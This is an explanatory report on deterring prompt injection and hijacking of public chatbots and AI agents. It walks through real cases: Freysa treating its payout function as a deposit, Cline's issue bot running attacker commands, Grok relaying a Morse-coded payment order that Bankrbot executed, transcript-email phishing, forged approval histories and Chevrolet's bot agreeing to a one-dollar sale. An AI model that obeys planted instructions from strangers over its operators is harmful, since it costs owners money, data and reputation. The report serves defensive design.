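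The next table compares published success rates with the rates that independent attempts would have produced. The models faced different tests, so the table doesn't rank them.

| Model | One attempt | Measured over several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
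| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | About 6% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They also reach 63% after 100 attempts, but this is a coincidence, since they start from a much higher rate than 1%.

All the measured rates are lower than the average success rate per attempt would predict if attempts were independent, because some targets are harder to attack than others. Suppose 2% of attempts work on half of all bots and none work on the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each bot, attackers will have hijacked only about 43% of them, and they can never get past 50%. Similarly, 9.26% of attempts succeeded in Anthropic's first coding test. At that rate, the chance that a given task would withstand 200 independent attempts is less than one in 200 million, yet nine of the 40 tasks did.

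Attackers can improve their prompts by learning from a target's responses. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested a method that uses one model to write attacks and another to score the target's responses, then develops the most promising attempts further. This worked 45.2% of the time on a small open model, compared with 24.1% for a method that used the target's internal calculations. But attacks developed on small models did not carry over to GPT-5. An attacker may therefore have to practise on the target or something very like it, and most public bots let strangers do this for free.

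### Message and turn limits

A limit on messages gives attackers fewer chances to practice. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 63% in 100. A turn limit, which ends a conversation after a fixed number of exchanges, also prevents an attacker from building up to a request gradually.

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, after long conversations had produced bizarre replies, including a declaration of love to a New York Times journalist. Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. But users complained, and Microsoft began to relax the limits within days. Later models were steadier, so this episode can't show how much the limits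 achieved by themselves.

Message limits suit a shop's chatbot better than a general-purpose one. A limit of 20 messages a day would hardly affect customers but would make a tool like ChipotlAI Max nearly useless, provided the operator could recognise returning visitors. If clearing the browser's stored data resets the count, getting around the limit takes only a few seconds.

A limit on the bot's total output is harder to evade. If the remoteli.io bot had been able to post only 20 replies an hour, most of its attackers would have had to wait a long time for a reply, but so would honest users. One attacker could also use up the allowance and silence the bot for everyone else.

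These changes hinder thieves and curious people who need many attempts to find a message that works, but they do little against a crowd whose members each paste in that same message once.

### Signing in

Requiring an account makes message limits harder to avoid, because the operator can count messages per account instead of per browser. It also adds some risk for attackers, who might hesitate to misuse a shop's bot when they can lose the account and it is often connected to their name, home address, payment card or past orders.

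A per-account limit on attempts works better when new accounts are hard to open. If an attacker needs 100 attempts and gets 20 per account, he has to open five accounts, which may take only a few minutes each on a social network. If the bot answers only accounts that are at least a month old, he has to plan ahead, which an opportunistic attacker by definition hasn't done. However, an attacker can still buy or steal old accounts.

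Requiring an account mostly burdens honest visitors. Many people asking about delivery times have never bought anything from the shop and may leave if they have to register first. A reasonable compromise is to answer general questions for anyone and require an account for long conversations or for anything that concerns a particular customer. This doesn't help account-recovery assistants such as Meta's, because their users can't log in.

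No experiment seems to have tested how requiring sign-in affects the number of hijackings. The argument for requiring it relies on reasoning about effort and risk and on experience with other online services.

### Payment and the Freysa game

Charging for each message is the most direct way to make retries expensive. In November 2024, anonymous developers tried this with Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the money would keep the money.

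The first message cost about $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%, so the price had passed $400 by the time someone won. The developers put up about $3,000 and added 70% of each fee to the prize. The 482nd message was the first to succeed, and its sender won roughly 13.2 ether, then worth about $47,000. The winner got the model to treat its function for paying money out as one for taking money in.

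Earlier messages were public, so later players could study what had failed. The attempts are therefore a poor guide to how likely the model is to resist a newcomer. The fees limited how often people tried. About 195 players sent the 482 messages, an average of two or three each, while participants in Gray Swan's free competition averaged nearly 600 attempts.

But the fees also funded the prize. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the prize exceeds the fee. At the start, with a $10 fee and a $3,000 prize, a player needed at least a 0.33% chance. By the end, the fee had grown about 42-fold and the prize about 16-fold, so a player needed about a 0.9% chance. If none of the fees had gone into the prize, it would have stayed at about $3,000, and a player would have needed a 14% chance to justify the final fee.

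The rising fee discouraged casual players but made the game more attractive to skilled ones. A player with a 0.5% chance of winning could expect to gain $5 from an attempt at the start and lose about $185 at the end, while the expected gain for a player with a 2% chance rose from $50 to more than $500. This effect is sensible in a contest but dangerous for a bot that guards money its owner wants to keep.

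A business that kept the fees would avoid this problem, although few could charge customers for asking about shoe sizes. Even a small fee might stop the prankster in the earlier example from retrying, but the thief had more to gain from each attempt and would pay much more. For people who want free computing, a fee equal to the cost of each reply removes the attraction.

Freysa was a single game that advertised its prize to people who wanted to attack it. It shows that charging fees doesn't make a model secure, but without a free version for comparison, it can't show how many attempts the fees prevented.

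### Who may trigger the bot: the Cline compromise

Some bots don't need to respond to everyone. An operator can limit a reply bot to accounts the operator follows, or a GitHub bot to people who have permission to change the project. Strangers then get no response, however they word their messages.

Cline, an AI coding tool, had a bot that read and helped sort each new issue on its public GitHub page. An issue is a bug report or request that anyone with a free account can file. The software that connected the model to GitHub normally ignores people who lack permission to change a project, but Cline had changed a setting so any user could trigger the bot. The bot could also run commands on the machine that handled the issues.

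The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could use the text of an issue to make Cline's bot run commands of their choice. The attacker could then tamper with stored files that Cline's release system later reused, and obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of the product. Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. After five weeks without a useful answer, he published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within the hour.

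Cline also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but left one working by mistake. On 17 February, someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers without their permission. That version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected was probably smaller, since automated systems account for many such downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was mild compared with what the attacker could have done with the same access.

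Cline withdrew the bad version, revoked the remaining credential and began publishing with short-lived credentials instead of permanent ones. Khan believes someone found his own test of the attack and copied it. If so, the attacker needed little originality, and triggering the bot was worth far more to them than a screenshot.

Restricting the trigger to trusted people would have blocked this route, but it would also have defeated much of the bot's purpose, which was to handle strangers' reports without taking up staff time. Staff could instead glance at each new issue and approve it before the bot reads it. This takes a little time for each report, and if a trusted employee starts the bot on an issue without reading it, the stranger's instructions still reach the model. The evidence here is one well-documented failure, which shows that an open trigger can be dangerous but not how often restricted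 ones prevent attacks.

### Warnings

Warnings raise the risk an attacker perceives. In the decoy-computer experiments mentioned earlier, researchers randomly assigned intruders to see a warning or not. Some studies compared the warning with a neutral message, such as a notice that the site was loading. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and determination, so a difference in behaviour probably comes from the message.

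In 2014, David Maimon and colleagues published two such experiments, one with 86 decoy computers and 1,058 intrusions, the other with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. The warning shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker when the computer had a fast internet connection, which suggests people are less willing to leave a valuable target.

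Researchers later studied what intruders did once inside. In 2015, Theodore Wilson and colleagues found that a notice about surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. In 2017, Alexander Testa and colleagues reported that a warning reduced activity among intruders with limited control of the computer but had no detectable effect on those with full control. NSCR, summarising this research, also found mixed effects on repeat intrusions and the number of commands. It also describes messages that steered young people away from attacks that flood a website with traffic. Such attacks had been rising and then levelled off, though a change in a trend is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

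These results apply only loosely to bots. The intruders had already broken into a computer and probably knew this was illegal. Someone who asks a shop's assistant for a rude poem has usually broken no law, so a warning of prosecution would be a bluff that many people would recognise. Some would take it as a challenge, as Cornish and Clarke feared. A screenshot of a stern warning followed by the rude poem would also be funnier than a screenshot of the poem alone.

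A more believable warning would state something the operator can do, such as that it records the conversation and may suspend the account. Suspension requires visitors to sign in, and the operator has to follow through often enough for people to believe the warning. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success and the warning shortened a visit from 100 attempts to 50, the chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to 39%. The warning would not stop a prank that needs only one copied message, and software that sends messages automatically may not process the warning.

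Greeting every customer with a threat will put some honest ones off, so it makes more sense to show the message only after a filter has flagged something suspicious. Even then, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%, hundreds of innocent customers a day could see it at a busy shop. A polite reminder of what the assistant is for would offend fewer of them than an accusation, but nobody has yet tested which wording deters hijackers better.

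## Design changes that lower the reward

Better models, filters and message limits make hijackings rarer, but an operator should still expect some to succeed. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates close to zero. Willison concluded that people who build such systems should plan for prompt injection instead of relying on a filter to catch it.

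Operators can plan for a successful hijacking by limiting how much it yields, as a shop does by keeping only small change in the till. In the attacker's rule, this lowers M, the money a success brings. The invented thief had a 5% chance of success and costs of 30, so he would give up if the bot could hand over less than 600. Even if every attempt worked, he would give up below 30. An operator can rarely estimate the chance of success reliably, but can often decide how much there is to take. A limit also reduces the loss if an attacker is not deterred and succeeds.

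### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to people who tag it on X. Bankrbot, also on X, lets users buy, sell or send cryptocurrency by tagging it in a post with instructions in ordinary language. Bankr, the company behind it, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and Grok's account had one.

Grok's wallet came to hold a lot of money almost by accident. As Peaster recounts in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025), an X user asked Grok on 7 March 2025 to name a new crypto token, a tradable digital asset. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user had Bankrbot create it. The token creator's trading fees went to Grok's wallet and passed $600,000 within a week.

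The theft took place on 4 May 2026. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership NFT (a digital certificate). The membership widened what the wallet could do. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker then posted a disguised payment request, reportedly in Morse code, which Grok translated into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB. He quickly sold the tokens, and his X account disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

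CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the membership in the wallet, while most other reports say he gave it. Both could be true if he had sent it earlier. The membership may not have been necessary, because a user had already got Grok to give away about 4 ether of its fees on the day DRB appeared, before Bankr launched the club. But Bankr rewrote its software between the two incidents, so the membership could have become necessary by 2026.

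Each bot did roughly what its designers intended. Grok translated some text, and Bankrbot carried out a clear instruction from the account that owned the wallet. Bankr said after the theft that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. This is reasonable for a person, who normally means what they post. But Grok often posts what strangers ask it to write, so anyone who could get it to post a sentence had some control over the wallet.

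### How much the attacker took and kept

BeInCrypto puts the loss at roughly $150,000 in its headline and about $174,000 at the moment of transfer, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts it at about $200,000. All three figures refer to the same 3 billion DRB tokens, so they differ only in the token price, which ranges from $50 to $67 per million.

ThreatCluster, a site that gathers security news, reports that the tokens' price temporarily fell by about 40%. Someone who sells steadily during such a fall receives about 20% less than they would have at the starting price, so the attacker probably made less than the tokens were worth when he took them. The $174,000 figure is the most useful measure of the loss because it refers to the transfer itself.

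Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said 80% of the funds had come back. If the funds were worth $174,000, the remaining 20% would be about $35,000. The 80% could refer to either the number of tokens or their value, which could differ because the attacker had already sold the tokens.

Accounts also differ on why he returned any of the tokens. CryptoSlate mentions reports that he kept some as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called it plain theft and told BeInCrypto that he offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If the group is right, neither bot's design contributed to the recovery, and a thief who hid his identity better would have kept everything.

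### The block that Bankr lost

Bankr had known about this danger for 14 months. After the loss in March 2025, it stopped its bot from responding to Grok. CoinGlass's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* reports the founder's explanation that Grok was not designed to look after a wallet. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* attributes the decision to the 17 tokens that users had created through Grok. The block prevented anyone from moving money by getting Grok to post a command.

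0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, and that the rule was left out when Bankr rewrote the agent. Reports from 2025 confirm that the block once existed, and the theft shows that it wasn't working on 4 May 2026. Only Bankr can know whether the rewrite was the cause, but the explanation is believable because it embarrasses Bankr.

Bankr could easily have caught the mistake by sending the new bot a harmless command from a test account on the blocked list and checking that nothing happened. One test is enough to check a rule that ignores one account, whereas testing a model takes more.

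Bankr added a stricter block on Grok's account after the theft. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, lists a larger breach at Bankr, in which an attacker accessed 14 users' wallets and took $440,000. Bankr suspended the affected functions and promised to repay the losses. SlowMist blames the trust between Grok and Bankrbot for this breach as well. That claim is hard to assess because a command from Grok's account should have moved money only from Grok's own wallet, and SlowMist's description is so similar to accounts of the May theft that it may mix the two. If SlowMist is right, blocking Grok's account did not solve the whole problem.

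### Where each measure would have broken the chain

The table lists controls in the order of the theft's steps, from the membership to the transfer. CryptoSlate drew up a similar list. The last column contains judgements about how the controls work, since nobody has repeated the attack with them in place.

| Step in the theft | Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The membership widened the wallet's permissions | The owner has to accept new powers before they apply | Stops the theft if the transfer needed the membership |
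| The attacker posted a disguised request | A filter decodes the post and inspects it | Uncertain, because another disguise might get through |
| Grok's reply tagged Bankrbot | Grok's software removes tags that could trigger other bots | Stops this route |
| Bankrbot read the reply as a command | Bankrbot ignores public text from other bots | Stops the theft |
| Bankrbot prepared the payment | A person has to confirm it outside X | Stops the theft unless the person approves it by mistake |
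| The wallet sent the tokens | It can pay only approved recipients | Stops the theft |
| The wallet sent the tokens | It can send at most $500 a day | Reduces the loss from about $174,000 to $500 |

The simplest way for Bankrbot to prevent the theft would have been to ignore Grok's posts. But blocking one account wouldn't protect other bots that repeat strangers' words and later acquire wallets. A safer rule is to never treat any bot's public posts as commands. Bankrbot can't always tell which accounts are automated, so it could instead ignore commands in an account's posts until the owner has enabled them.

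Bankr has chosen a weaker version of this, a setting that lets each owner switch off commands from replies on X. BeInCrypto reports that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so probably nobody would have changed the setting. Two-factor authentication on Instagram had the same weakness, because it protected only people who had turned it on.

### Limits outside the model

A spending limit works best when ordinary code checks each payment the model proposes, because an attacker may talk the model out of a limit in its instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents can be manipulated into giving away your crypto* (2025) describes a study in which Princeton researchers planted false memories in the kind of AI agents people use to manage crypto wallets. Defences in the prompt were not enough to stop these attacks, and the false memories could persist from one conversation to the next.

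Code that compares a payment with a limit gives the same answer however an attacker words a request. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, rejects any payment from an agent's wallet that exceeds the owner's limit or breaks the owner's rules on recipients. If the owner sets no limit, the wallet can send up to 100 USDC (about $100) a month.

Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated support page, gives default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. At that rate, a thief would need 348 days to take $174,000. Either Bankr introduced the limits after the theft or they did not apply to Grok's wallet. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, reports that the membership allowed the wallet to bypass the standard limits. If so, a stranger could remove the protection by giving the wallet a membership. Only the owner should be able to raise a limit, preferably after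 a delay that gives them time to notice a change they didn't make.

An agent's wallet needs a limit on total spending as well as on each payment. KeeperHub, which provides wallets for AI agents, warns that the check on the user's own machine evaluates each payment separately, so any number of small ones can pass. KeeperHub's servers therefore enforce a daily cap. They also ask for approval at 50 USDC and block payments above 100 USDC.

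Limits on total refunds matter even more for a public bot because strangers copy each other's attacks. Suppose a shop's assistant can refund up to $30 without approval. One thief costs the shop $30, but a thousand people who paste in the same message cost it $30,000. With a budget of $500 a day across all customers, the assistant would stop after 16 such refunds. Honest customers would then have to wait for staff, so an attacker could still use up the budget just to cause trouble.

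A list of approved recipients is stricter than a cap, because the attacker gets nothing unless he controls an address on the list. It suits a business that pays the same few suppliers. A shop can get much of the same protection by sending refunds only to the card that paid for the order. But a list is inconvenient for people who use Bankrbot to pay someone new, which may be why Bankr leaves it off by default.

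The simplest way to cap the reward is to keep the bot's balance small. Bankr advises developers to give an autonomous agent its own wallet and fund it with limited amounts. Grok had a separate wallet, but trading fees kept accumulating in it, and nobody seems to have been responsible for moving them somewhere safer.

### Emailed transcripts

Operators can't limit a power that they don't recognise as one. Inti De Ceukelaire gave an example at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting security flaws. He had earned more than $50,000 in such payments in a few weekends by examining companies' customer-service bots.

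Many customer-service bots offer to email a transcript of the chat. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire explain in *Hacking AI customer service agents* (2026) that because the customer writes half of the transcript, a stranger can choose some of the text that the company's own system sends. One bot also accepted messages by email without properly checking who had sent them, so De Ceukelaire could use it to send someone else a phishing email (a fraudulent message meant to obtain something like a password) from the company's support address.

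Even without a wallet, this bot was useful to a thief because its emails really came from the company, which could make a fraudulent message look trustworthy. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would not treat misuse of the transcript feature as urgent by itself. That is understandable when the email can reach only the person who asked for it, but the risk grows once a stranger can choose the recipient.

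Dartmouth's *Email Tool* lets the college's chat model send email only to the address of the person who is logged in, so users can't make it email anyone else. A shop that serves people without accounts could send a fixed message with a link to the transcript, so that strangers can't write the text of the email. The chatbot company Chat Thing's help page, *Connect an email inbox to your bot*, advises operators to connect a mailbox only to bots that trusted people use.

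De Ceukelaire was looking for failures, not testing a representative sample, so his findings can't show how common this flaw is among customer-service bots. Intigriti also benefits when companies worry about their security. Still, companies paid for the reports, which suggests they took at least some of the problems seriously.

### Confirmation by a person or through another channel

A bot can also prepare an action and leave the final decision to a person. If 1% of 10,000 daily conversations led to an approval request, and each request took a minute to check, staff would spend less than two hours a day on approvals, compared with 500 hours to read every conversation live.

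The request for approval has to go somewhere the attacker can't answer it. If Bankrbot had asked Grok on X to confirm the token transfer, the attacker could have tried to get Grok to confirm it. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes an Amazon service that keeps the user's decisions separate from the agent. The user puts money into the wallet through a portal that the agent can't reach or see, and the agent can't spend it until the user also gives permission. Each payment session has a budget and a time limit.

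OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions somebody has authorised. Bankrbot identified the command as coming from Grok's account, but it had no evidence that anyone responsible for the account wanted the payment. A request for confirmation would probably have gone unanswered, since nobody at xAI was looking after the wallet. The tokens would then have stayed in the wallet, which is the right result when it is unattended.

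However, people can approve the wrong thing. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe messages that look harmless to the human reviewer but contain different text for the model. Other messages include a forged history that makes an attacker's words look like an earlier approval by staff. In one example, this leads to a refund of $4,200. Reviewers are harder to fool if the approval screen takes the recipient and amount directly from the payment, and the reasons for it from the company's records instead of the conversation.

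### Two rules for combining powers

Some agent capabilities are fairly safe on their own but become dangerous when combined. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

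Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argued, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private information and communicate externally should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The user could let it read only messages from trusted senders, or keep it away from private information. The assistant could also read everything but write to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

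The next table applies both rules to the theft.

| System | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Grok alone | Two of three: it reads strangers' posts and replies in public | Two of three, for the same reason |
| Bankrbot alone, if Grok's posts count as trusted | One of three: it can communicate externally | Two of three: it has access to wallets and can move money |
| Both bots together | Two of three: the theft needed no private data | All three, so payments need approval |

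The trifecta doesn't cover this case because the attacker wanted money, not information. John, in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, notes that anyone could look up the wallet online. Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomed Meta's version because it also covers actions that change something.

The Rule of Two does reveal the danger, but only when it is applied to both bots together. Separately, xAI could have judged Grok acceptable as a chatbot that reads posts and writes replies, and Bankr could have judged Bankrbot acceptable as a tool that obeys wallet owners. Bankr could see the danger more easily because it had created the wallet and had already seen Grok give money away. An operator whose bot takes commands in public should treat every post as untrustworthy, even one from an authorized account.

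Meta's rule also treats a wallet holding $5 the same as one holding $500,000, so it can't replace a spending cap. Its protection depends on what counts as a reliable check. Meta's own support assistant, widely released about five months after the rule, had all three properties and relied on a faulty email check. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to established principles, such as giving software only the permissions it needs. No published study seems to have measured whether operators who follow either rule lose less to attackers.

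### The cost of removing powers

A bot that can only answer questions is still of some use, but it gives a hijacker little to gain. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the security company Pen Test Partners had bypassed the safety restrictions on the train operator Eurostar's chatbot and extracted internal information about the system. Little was at stake because the bot had no connection to sensitive customer data. Pen Test Partners warned that the same flaws could become more serious if Eurostar let the bot handle bookings or accounts, the functions that would make it most useful to passengers.

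Operators can avoid some of this conflict by giving the bot no more authority than the person it is talking to. A logged-in customer could then change his own booking but nobody else's, even if he redirected the model. Companies don't always do this with the bots their own staff use. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports on a month of tests against two workplace assistants that carried out requests with the broad permissions of their own service accounts instead of those of the employee who asked.

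A cap can preserve most of a bot's usefulness if most honest requests are small. Suppose the shop in the earlier example receives 900 refund requests a month for $30 or less, with an average of $15, and another 100 for larger amounts. The assistant can settle 90% of the requests and pass the rest to staff. Its honest refunds come to about $450 a day, which leaves $50 of the $500 daily budget for busy days. The shop might prefer a budget of $700 so that fewer customers have to wait, though it could then lose more money.

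The same compromise is harder for Bankr because its customers want to move large sums with a casual post. A trader who wants to send $50,000 quickly won't be satisfied with a limit of $500 a day. Grok's wallet didn't have to meet such demands. Bankr offers developers a read-only mode in which an agent can look up balances and prices but can't trade or transfer anything. xAI would have lost very little if Grok's wallet had been restricted in a similar way, since the company apparently never asked for a wallet. Operators can start by restricting powers that nobody needs, such as this wallet's ability to trade and transfer funds.

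### Why pranksters are mostly unaffected

Spending caps, recipient lists and narrower permissions protect money, data and accounts, but pranksters want none of these. Hundreds of people hijacked the remoteli.io bot, even though it would have satisfied both Willison's rule and Meta's because it read strangers' tweets and posted replies but had no private data and no access to a sensitive system.

Both rules leave out this problem by design. Meta says its rule doesn't prevent some less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's reply. Willison now uses "jailbreaking" to mean tricking a model into embarrassing the company behind it, and treats that as separate from prompt injection.

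An operator can make theft less rewarding by adding a check between the bot's text and any payment. This check doesn't deter pranksters, whose reward is the attention the text gets once it appears. Requiring a person to approve every reply would stop most pranks, but it would also remove the main reason for having a bot.

Limits on reply length are more useful against people who want free computing than against people who want to embarrass the company. A cap of 250 tokens per reply makes it tedious to extract a long computer program, but it leaves room to answer a question about a delivery or to write a rude poem about the company.

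## What the audience contributes, and what happens when it is removed

Pranksters' reward is the audience's attention (A in the attacker's rule), which an operator can influence by deciding who sees the bot's replies.

### Reward, lesson and prize

An audience rewards bot hijackers with laughter, reposts and recognition. Its members also learn the method, because the exchange shows which words worked. Hijackers who want to embarrass the operator need an audience too, since a rude poem about a company causes no embarrassment unless other people read it.

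These effects can occur separately. Thieves learned the method used against Meta from Telegram channels, and they had no need of applause. Members of an enthusiasts' forum may admire a clever attack that the operator never hears about. A newspaper can embarrass a company without printing the message used to hijack its bot.

When an attack on a brand's public bot works, the stranger's message and the bot's reply appear in the same thread, so readers can see how to repeat it. The company's name and logo appear above the reply, and anyone who doubts that it is real can click on it. This helps explain how a few attacks on remoteli.io's bot became hundreds within a day.

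Audiences also lead later attackers to overestimate their chances, because people post their successes but seldom their failures. The invented prankster from earlier, with F = 1, A = 8 and C = 2, attacks only if 1 + 8p is greater than 2, so he must believe that more than one attempt in eight will work. He therefore shouldn't attack a bot that resists 99 attempts in 100. But if his timeline shows ten screenshots of the bot misbehaving and none of it refusing, he will probably think the odds are good.

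### Tay on Twitter

Microsoft unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on the effect of an audience. It released a chatbot called Tay on public Twitter in March 2016 and a successor, Zo, mainly on private messaging apps nine months later. People made Tay serve their purposes by writing to it. This was not prompt injection, because both bots predate today's models and neither worked from a written prompt that a stranger could override.

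On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a bot designed to chat like a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people it talked to. By the next day, Fortune (2016) was reporting that Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

eWEEK's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* quotes a company spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort by some users. BuzzFeed News reports that people organised much of it on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. They had two ways in. Tay would repeat a sentence on request, which let a stranger dictate a tweet word for word. It also absorbed what people told it and could use the material in replies to others. Dictation doesn't account for everything, since Tay answered a plain question about whether the Holocaust had happened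 by saying that it was made up.

*Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's apology, pointed out that a similar bot, XiaoIce, was already talking to some 40 million people in China, so Microsoft had some reason to expect that Tay would be safe.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. Tay got stuck in a loop and several times a second tweeted the same complaint about people going too fast. Because each tweet mentioned Tay's own account, the tweets appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, so this time a fault became a public spectacle without an attack.

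### What Microsoft changed for Zo

Zo appeared on the messaging app Kik in early December 2016. Microsoft (2016) formally announced it on the 13th, saying it had already talked to more than 100,000 people in the United States, one of them for nearly ten hours. It later became available on other services, including Facebook Messenger, Skype and GroupMe. Microsoft retired it in stages between March and September 2019, so Zo lasted about 33 months.

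Zo survived, but it didn't always behave well. In July 2017, when a BuzzFeed News reporter asked it about healthcare, it said in only its fourth message that the Quran was "very violent". Microsoft said that such answers were rare, that it had taken action and that it would keep the bot running. It also said it had seen no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo, which is the most interesting difference from Tay. The two bots used the same underlying technology, although Microsoft described Zo's as more evolved.

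A journalist in Entrepreneur inferred, plausibly, that Microsoft chose Kik because of Tay's public collapse. But Microsoft changed much more than the audience.

| Feature | Tay | Zo | How it could explain Zo's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where replies appeared | Mostly in public tweets | Mostly in private messages | Nobody could watch an attack or copy it from the thread |
| Who could start | Anyone with a Twitter account | At first, people with an invitation | Fewer strangers, and a delay before each could begin |
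| Identity | A Twitter username | Kik username and Twitter handle, requested at sign-up | Troublemakers were easier to trace |
| Learning | New material could reach other users almost at once | Staff say they introduced new abilities methodically | A crowd could not quickly teach it slogans |
| Repeating on request | Yes | No reports of it | Strangers had less control over exact wording |
| Sensitive subjects | Prepared answers on a few | Refusals on many | Fewer shocking replies to collect |
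| Publicity | Prominent launch | Quiet launch | Fewer people knew about it |

The details of the invitations come from Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016). The row on learning is the least certain, because Microsoft also said that Zo learned from its conversations but never published how.

Any of these differences could have kept Zo out of trouble, but comparing one bot of each kind can't show which ones mattered. Tay also ran on Kik and GroupMe, and the scandal came from Twitter, but this proves little because few people would have known what Tay said in private chats.

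A third bot, Mitsuku, is more useful evidence. It remembered things within a conversation but used them with other people only after a human supervisor had approved them. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of Pandorabots, the chatbot hosting company that ran Mitsuku, told Quartz in *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that trolls had organised on 4chan to corrupt the bot several times and failed. Kunze was promoting her own product, but if she was right, a crowd can form against a bot whose conversations are mostly private, and controlling what the bot learns can defeat that crowd without changing the audience.

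Twitter probably supplied most of Tay's attackers, and dictation and instant learning probably let them do so much damage. Restricting Tay to private messages would probably have made it less attractive to them, but it could still have gone badly wrong if it passed slogans from one user to the next.

A bot's reply in a private chat can still reach the public. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports that in August 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent removed two bots from its chat app, including Microsoft's XiaoBing (another rendering of XiaoIce's Chinese name). XiaoBing had told a user that its "China dream" was to go to America, and the remark became known because someone posted screen grabs on another site. This was perhaps not a hijacking, since the user may only have asked a question.

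### The Chevrolet chatbot

In December 2023 the same thing happened on a larger scale to a bot built on a modern language model. Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, had a chat window on its website that ran on ChatGPT, and only the visitor could see the conversation. Fullpath, which sells marketing software to dealers, had installed it there and, by its chief executive's estimate, on several hundred other dealers' sites.

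Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces how the audience formed. On Saturday 16 December, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars when he noticed a label saying that ChatGPT powered the chat. He wondered how general the bot was, so he asked it to write a computer program, and it did. His screenshots collected thousands of likes and reposts on Mastodon. Within hours someone had copied them to X, where they spread much further.

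Others then tried the site themselves. On Sunday Chris Bakke got the bot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and announced on X that he had just bought it, in a post that Gizmodo reproduces. According to The Decoder, Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and got the bot to lower the price of a smaller car from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a weekend at a resort. None of them got a car at these prices, and Business Insider noted that the dollar deal was not legally binding.

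Colombia One, which is not a strong source, reports that Bakke's post got more than 20 million views. The figure presumably comes from X's counter, which measures how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people read it. But even a tenth of that would be many times the traffic of a local car dealer's website.

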